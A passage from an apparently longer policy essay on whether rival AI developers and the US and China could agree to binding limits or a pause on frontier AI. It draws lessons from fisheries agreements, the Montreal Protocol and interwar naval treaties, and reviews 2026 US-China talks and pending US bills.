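The companies' record is a fairly good guide to what happens when a developer can amend its own promise. Such promises led to better protections and, in OpenAI's case, to a few weeks of partial restraint. But they are unlikely to make a leading company pause for a year while its competitors continue.

The failure of companies' own commitments does not show that binding agreements would also fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same company may race or pace itself, depending on what it expects its rival to do. Anthropic withdrew its promise, as we would expect whether or not a joint limit would hold. No company on record has faced an expensive halt that an outsider could enforce, so there is no direct evidence about whether one would comply.

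A binding agreement would address the lack of reciprocity, and penalties could change the incentives, but it might make the ambiguity worse. Anthropic was interpreting its own promise, so it could be cautious and apply level 3 protections to models that it wasn't sure needed them. If Birch had to stop a profitable project whenever a judge ruled against it, its lawyers would contest every doubtful result. Anthropic found the thresholds too ambiguous to use to persuade other people, and it would be harder still to use them to persuade a company determined not to be convinced.

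## What states have agreed before the evidence was in

States have made binding agreements to limit fishing, industrial chemicals and battleships, sometimes before they knew how serious the danger was or which of them would lose most.

### Closing a fishery before it opened

Sea ice used to keep fishing boats out of the central Arctic Ocean all year. By the 2010s, up to about 40% of its international waters were free of ice in some summers. Nobody knew whether these waters held enough fish to be worth catching, or how much fishing the ecosystem could stand. In 2018, nine countries and the European Union agreed to keep their commercial fleets out until they knew more. The signatories included the five countries whose coasts surround the area and others with large fishing fleets, such as China, Japan and South Korea.

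The agreement took effect in 2021 for an initial 16 years. The parties run a joint research programme and meet at least every two years to consider whether to set up a body to manage a fishery. They decide by consensus, so the area stays closed unless they all accept rules for opening it. From 2037 the agreement renews automatically every five years unless a party objects.

Governments had already seen a fishery collapse before they agreed on limits. In the 1980s, fleets from several countries caught pollock in the Donut Hole, an area of international waters in the Bering Sea. The catch reached about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 and had almost vanished by 1992. The countries stopped fishing in 1993 and signed a treaty the next year that lets them resume once the region's pollock stock reaches 1.67 million tonnes. Finke found this kind of restart condition missing from other treaties. The stock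 has never reached that level, and the fishery is still closed.

No commercial fishery has opened in the central Arctic either. That is weak evidence that states will keep such promises, because the area is remote and may not have many fish. Agreement was easier to reach because no government had to order working crews to stop. A stopping point well above the abilities of current AI systems has some of the same advantage, although developers are already spending heavily to get beyond it.

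### A formula that cuts the catch

Countries that share a fish stock used to argue over the catch limit every time scientists produced a new estimate. Some now use a harvest control rule, which fixes in advance how the limit will change with the estimate. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, which has more than 50 members, adopted one for northern albacore tuna in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

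The rule starts from the stock size that would support the largest sustainable catch. If the stock is at least that big, boats may fish at 80% of the rate that would produce that catch. If it is smaller, the permitted rate falls in a straight line, reaching 10% when the stock is down to 40% of that size. If a new estimate puts the stock at 70% of that size instead of 100%, the permitted rate falls from 80% to 45%. Because the stock is also smaller, the catch limit falls by about 61%.

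Before the commission adopted the rule, scientists simulated how it would perform if their estimates of the stock were wrong in various ways. The commission's members could therefore bargain over how the rule would work in many possible futures instead of over next year's catch.

The rule has not yet required a painful cut. The limit rose from 28,000 tonnes in 2017 to 33,600 for 2018, 37,801 for 2021 and 47,251 for 2024. The albacore case shows that more than 50 governments can agree on a formula and follow it while it raises their limit, but it is little evidence of what they would do if the formula cut most of their catch. A member can also escape the limit by filing an objection.

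Mackerel in the northeast Atlantic shows how such an arrangement can fail. The countries that catch it have generally accepted the scientists' advice on the total catch. But around 2010 the fish moved north into the waters of Iceland and the Faroe Islands, and the countries couldn't agree on new shares. Each set its own quota, and for more than a decade the combined catch was typically about 40% above that advice. In 2025, scientists called for a cut of about 70%.

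Alder and Birch would have to divide any limit on total computing power between them, and they should agree on their shares when they agree on the total. They wouldn't need to agree on shares for a complete halt, since both would stop.

### Limits that tighten without starting again

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had known about the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica for two years but still disagreed about its cause. Aircraft were sampling the air there that month. The results pointed clearly to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, but came too late to inform the negotiations.

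The original limits were modest. Industrial countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve it by the end of the century. The protocol also requires expert panels to review the science at least every four years. If the panels find the limits too weak, the parties can tighten them for any chemical already on the list. They try to reach consensus first, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party after about six months, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

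In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had more time to comply, and a fund helped them pay for it. The world has now phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered by the early agreements. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

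In practice the parties have relied on consensus, but a country that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain by holding out. Alder and Birch can't copy the two-thirds rule, because with only two companies neither can outvote the other. However, their technical body's power to tighten a limit for a few months would have a similar effect.

One violation became public in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Finding the problem took about six years, even though it was measurable in the air all over the world. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but on Gan's numbers, a violator that had stopped halfway to the most advanced AI would need only three months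 to reach it.

The protocol was also an unusually good bargain. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained more than $1 trillion even if no other country had cut its use of CFCs. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the United States was in the Safe Harmony world, where a state holds back regardless of what it expects its rival to do.

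### Limits that lapse when someone exceeds them

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The treaty allowed Japan three tons for every five it allowed the United States and Britain each. It ended an expensive building race, but it limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, so the navies began competing to build cruisers instead.

The United States, Britain and Japan signed a treaty in London in 1930 that limited their cruisers and smaller warships. France and Italy refused to join that part of the treaty, which worried Britain, so the three countries included an escalator clause. If one of them decided that an outsider's new ships threatened its security, it could exceed its own limit after telling the other two by how much, and they could then make proportionate increases. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep some old destroyers.

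By then Japan had walked out of the talks on the next treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed without it in March 1936. They limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, with two conditions:

- If Japan or Italy had not accepted the gun limit by April 1, 1937, it would rise to 16 inches.
- If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, the parties could exceed them after giving notice and consulting one another.

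Japan refused, and the gun limit rose. The United States could still redesign its new battleships to use larger guns, but Britain had been in more of a hurry and built its own with 14-inch guns.

The condition about larger ships was harder to apply, because Japan kept its construction secret. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to answer, and they treated the refusal as sufficient reason to use the clause. In June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

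Alder and Birch could borrow the rule that refusing to answer has the same effect as exceeding the limit. If Birch shuts out the inspectors, Alder shouldn't have to prove what Birch is building before it can respond. But the rule doesn't settle how large the response should be, and the naval powers guessed badly at that even though they knew a response was justified.

The escalator clause differed from OpenAI's provision for lowering its safeguards because each country had to tell the others how far it would exceed the limits, and they could match it. This kept the three powers within a common limit until war broke out in 1939. The clause didn't restrain Japan, and it allowed those powers to build larger ships. If the danger comes from the technology itself, a clause like this protects the careful party from falling behind but brings everyone closer to catastrophe.

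### How far these cases resemble AI

| Agreement | Value of what states gave up | Could others see cheating? | Could they survive a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Arctic fishing | Low, because no fishery existed | Mostly, because ships are visible from the air and from space | Yes, though fish stocks may take decades to recover |
| Albacore rule | Moderate, and only when the stock is low | Partly, because crews can under-report catches | Yes, if countries cut catches in time |
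| Montreal Protocol | Low to moderate, because industry could develop substitutes | Yes, but it could take years | Yes, because the damage built up slowly |
| Naval treaties | High, because battleships were central to national power | Partly, because a ship's size is easier to hide than the ship | Usually, because a battleship took years to build |
| AI stopping point | Potentially very high | Partly, because data centers are easier to see than the work inside them | Perhaps not |

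The naval treaties are the closest match for what AI developers would give up, and they are the ones that broke down. Their limits on battleships held for over a decade, so the breakdown doesn't prove that agreements about valuable technology must fail. But the successes of the Montreal Protocol and the Arctic agreement are a poor guide to what governments would do if they thought AI would decide which of them was stronger.

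None of the four cases involved a mistake that could leave every party unable to respond. Barrett's theory implies that such a danger gives rivals more reason to agree, if they believe the danger is real and know roughly where it starts. It also makes slow correction much less useful. The fisheries commission can adjust its albacore limit every few years because some fish usually survive overfishing.

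### What the United States and China have agreed

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Days later, Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents.

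*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' accounts, which are almost identical, but the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The difference may be harmless in a plan to exchange messages, but to agree on a stopping point, the two governments would have to define which systems they meant.

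Shortly before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

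The political scientist Erica Lonergan considers these plans confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating a conflict by accident. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the plans don't restrain either country's AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement, and thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control.

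An incident channel could still make a later agreement easier, because a warning is more useful if both governments hear it. But a government can only pass on what it knows, so a channel would not have carried news of the July break-in any sooner unless someone had been required to tell a government before Hugging Face disclosed it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This broadens a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)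 notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work.

This promise also covers only how armed forces use AI and sets no limit on how capable AI becomes. Both countries could keep it while racing to build systems that nobody could control.

Trump also said that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. As of early December 2026, neither government has announced an agreed capability threshold or a trigger for a pause. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

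Their stated views suggest they won't agree on one soon. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. In Shenzhen he endorsed minimum guardrails and rejected strong regulation on the same day. Bessent argues that US labs must stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

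China's government talks more about keeping AI under control. In its account of the September summit, it said that "AI must be kept under human control" and called for the two countries to prevent misuse together. But its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and its accounts of the talks don't mention a slower pace.

### Would China accept second place?

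The legal scholar Peter Salib expects China to reject any pacing deal that would leave it permanently behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), which he wrote with Simon Goldstein, argues that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that restrains both countries.

The first part of the argument fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the weaker state objects to a pause that preserves the leader's advantage. Japan, for example, accepted a limit on battleship tonnage in 1922 that was three-fifths that of the United States or Britain, but by the mid-1930s its leaders demanded equality and left the naval talks when they didn't get it.

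The threat would work by making a race less attractive. Suppose a pause that kept the two countries in their present positions was worth 2 to China, and racing was worth 3. China would refuse the pause. If it expected to lose 1.5 in trade by racing, racing would be worth only 1.5 and it should accept. The United States could also offer better terms, such as letting China close part of the gap before the pause began. If that raised the value of the pause to 2.8, the threatened loss would need to be only a little over 0.2.

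A smaller threat would be easier to believe, because restricting trade would also hurt the United States. China could retaliate, most obviously by limiting exports of the rare earths that many electronic products need.

The threat may also be weakening. China can currently buy Nvidia's H200 chip, which is not the company's most advanced, but Bessent said China was ordering few because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expected further American restrictions to push the country toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, the United States will have less leverage later, which is a reason to negotiate early.

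Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again. Such restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they give China no reason to slow down voluntarily unless doing so would get the restrictions lifted. Salib's threat would therefore have to be conditional to work as he intends.

Economic pressure can also backfire. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to make it withdraw from its conquests in Asia. Japan's leaders saw that their navy would weaken as its fuel ran out, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December. A Chinese government that expected throttling to put it further behind every year might decide to take a risk while it still could.

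### A Chinese view of conditional pauses

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to pause if other laboratories verifiably did the same. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, raises doubts about the offer. The researchers don't speak for China's government, but Chinese negotiators might well share their doubts.

Some of these doubts are about Anthropic's motives. It filed to go public three days before it made the offer and released two powerful new models five days after. Its best-known restrictions on military use cover mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Fudan researchers argue that these restrictions mainly protect people in the United States. Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the US National Security Agency use one of its models for offensive cyber operations. The Fudan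 researchers think a call for a global pause from such a company could easily become a tool of competition between states.

They also doubt that a pause could work. In May, eight US technology companies agreed to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks. The Fudan researchers think this will make advanced AI harder to monitor. The arrangement also weakens Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that governments could keep military computing separate from the computers inspectors would visit.

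They argue that AI might go through several generations while governments negotiated a pause. This is a serious objection to waiting until a dangerous system exists before negotiating. It applies much less if governments agree in advance on a stopping point and a formula for adjusting it.

They add that thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups also develop AI, so a pause among leading laboratories would not cover most of them. But most of these groups can't afford to train a frontier model, so an agreement could leave them out until better algorithms made training cheaper.

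The Fudan researchers conclude that companies can't arrange a global pause without states to enforce it. On June 12, the US government had ordered Anthropic to block everyone who wasn't a US national from using the two new models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all customers. The order showed that a government can quickly interrupt access to a frontier model. But Chinese observers had little reason to see it as a step toward shared restraint, since it was designed to keep American technology from foreigners.

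### Bills that would let the US government set limits

The United States would also need the power to make its companies obey any limit it agreed with China. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer.

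The other two bills would give the government less control over the pace of AI development. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This could delay the release, but the company could still train a stronger model in the meantime. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's pretraining loss would fall by about 0.23 in that time, so a limit in the act might be out of date before the regulator could enforce it.
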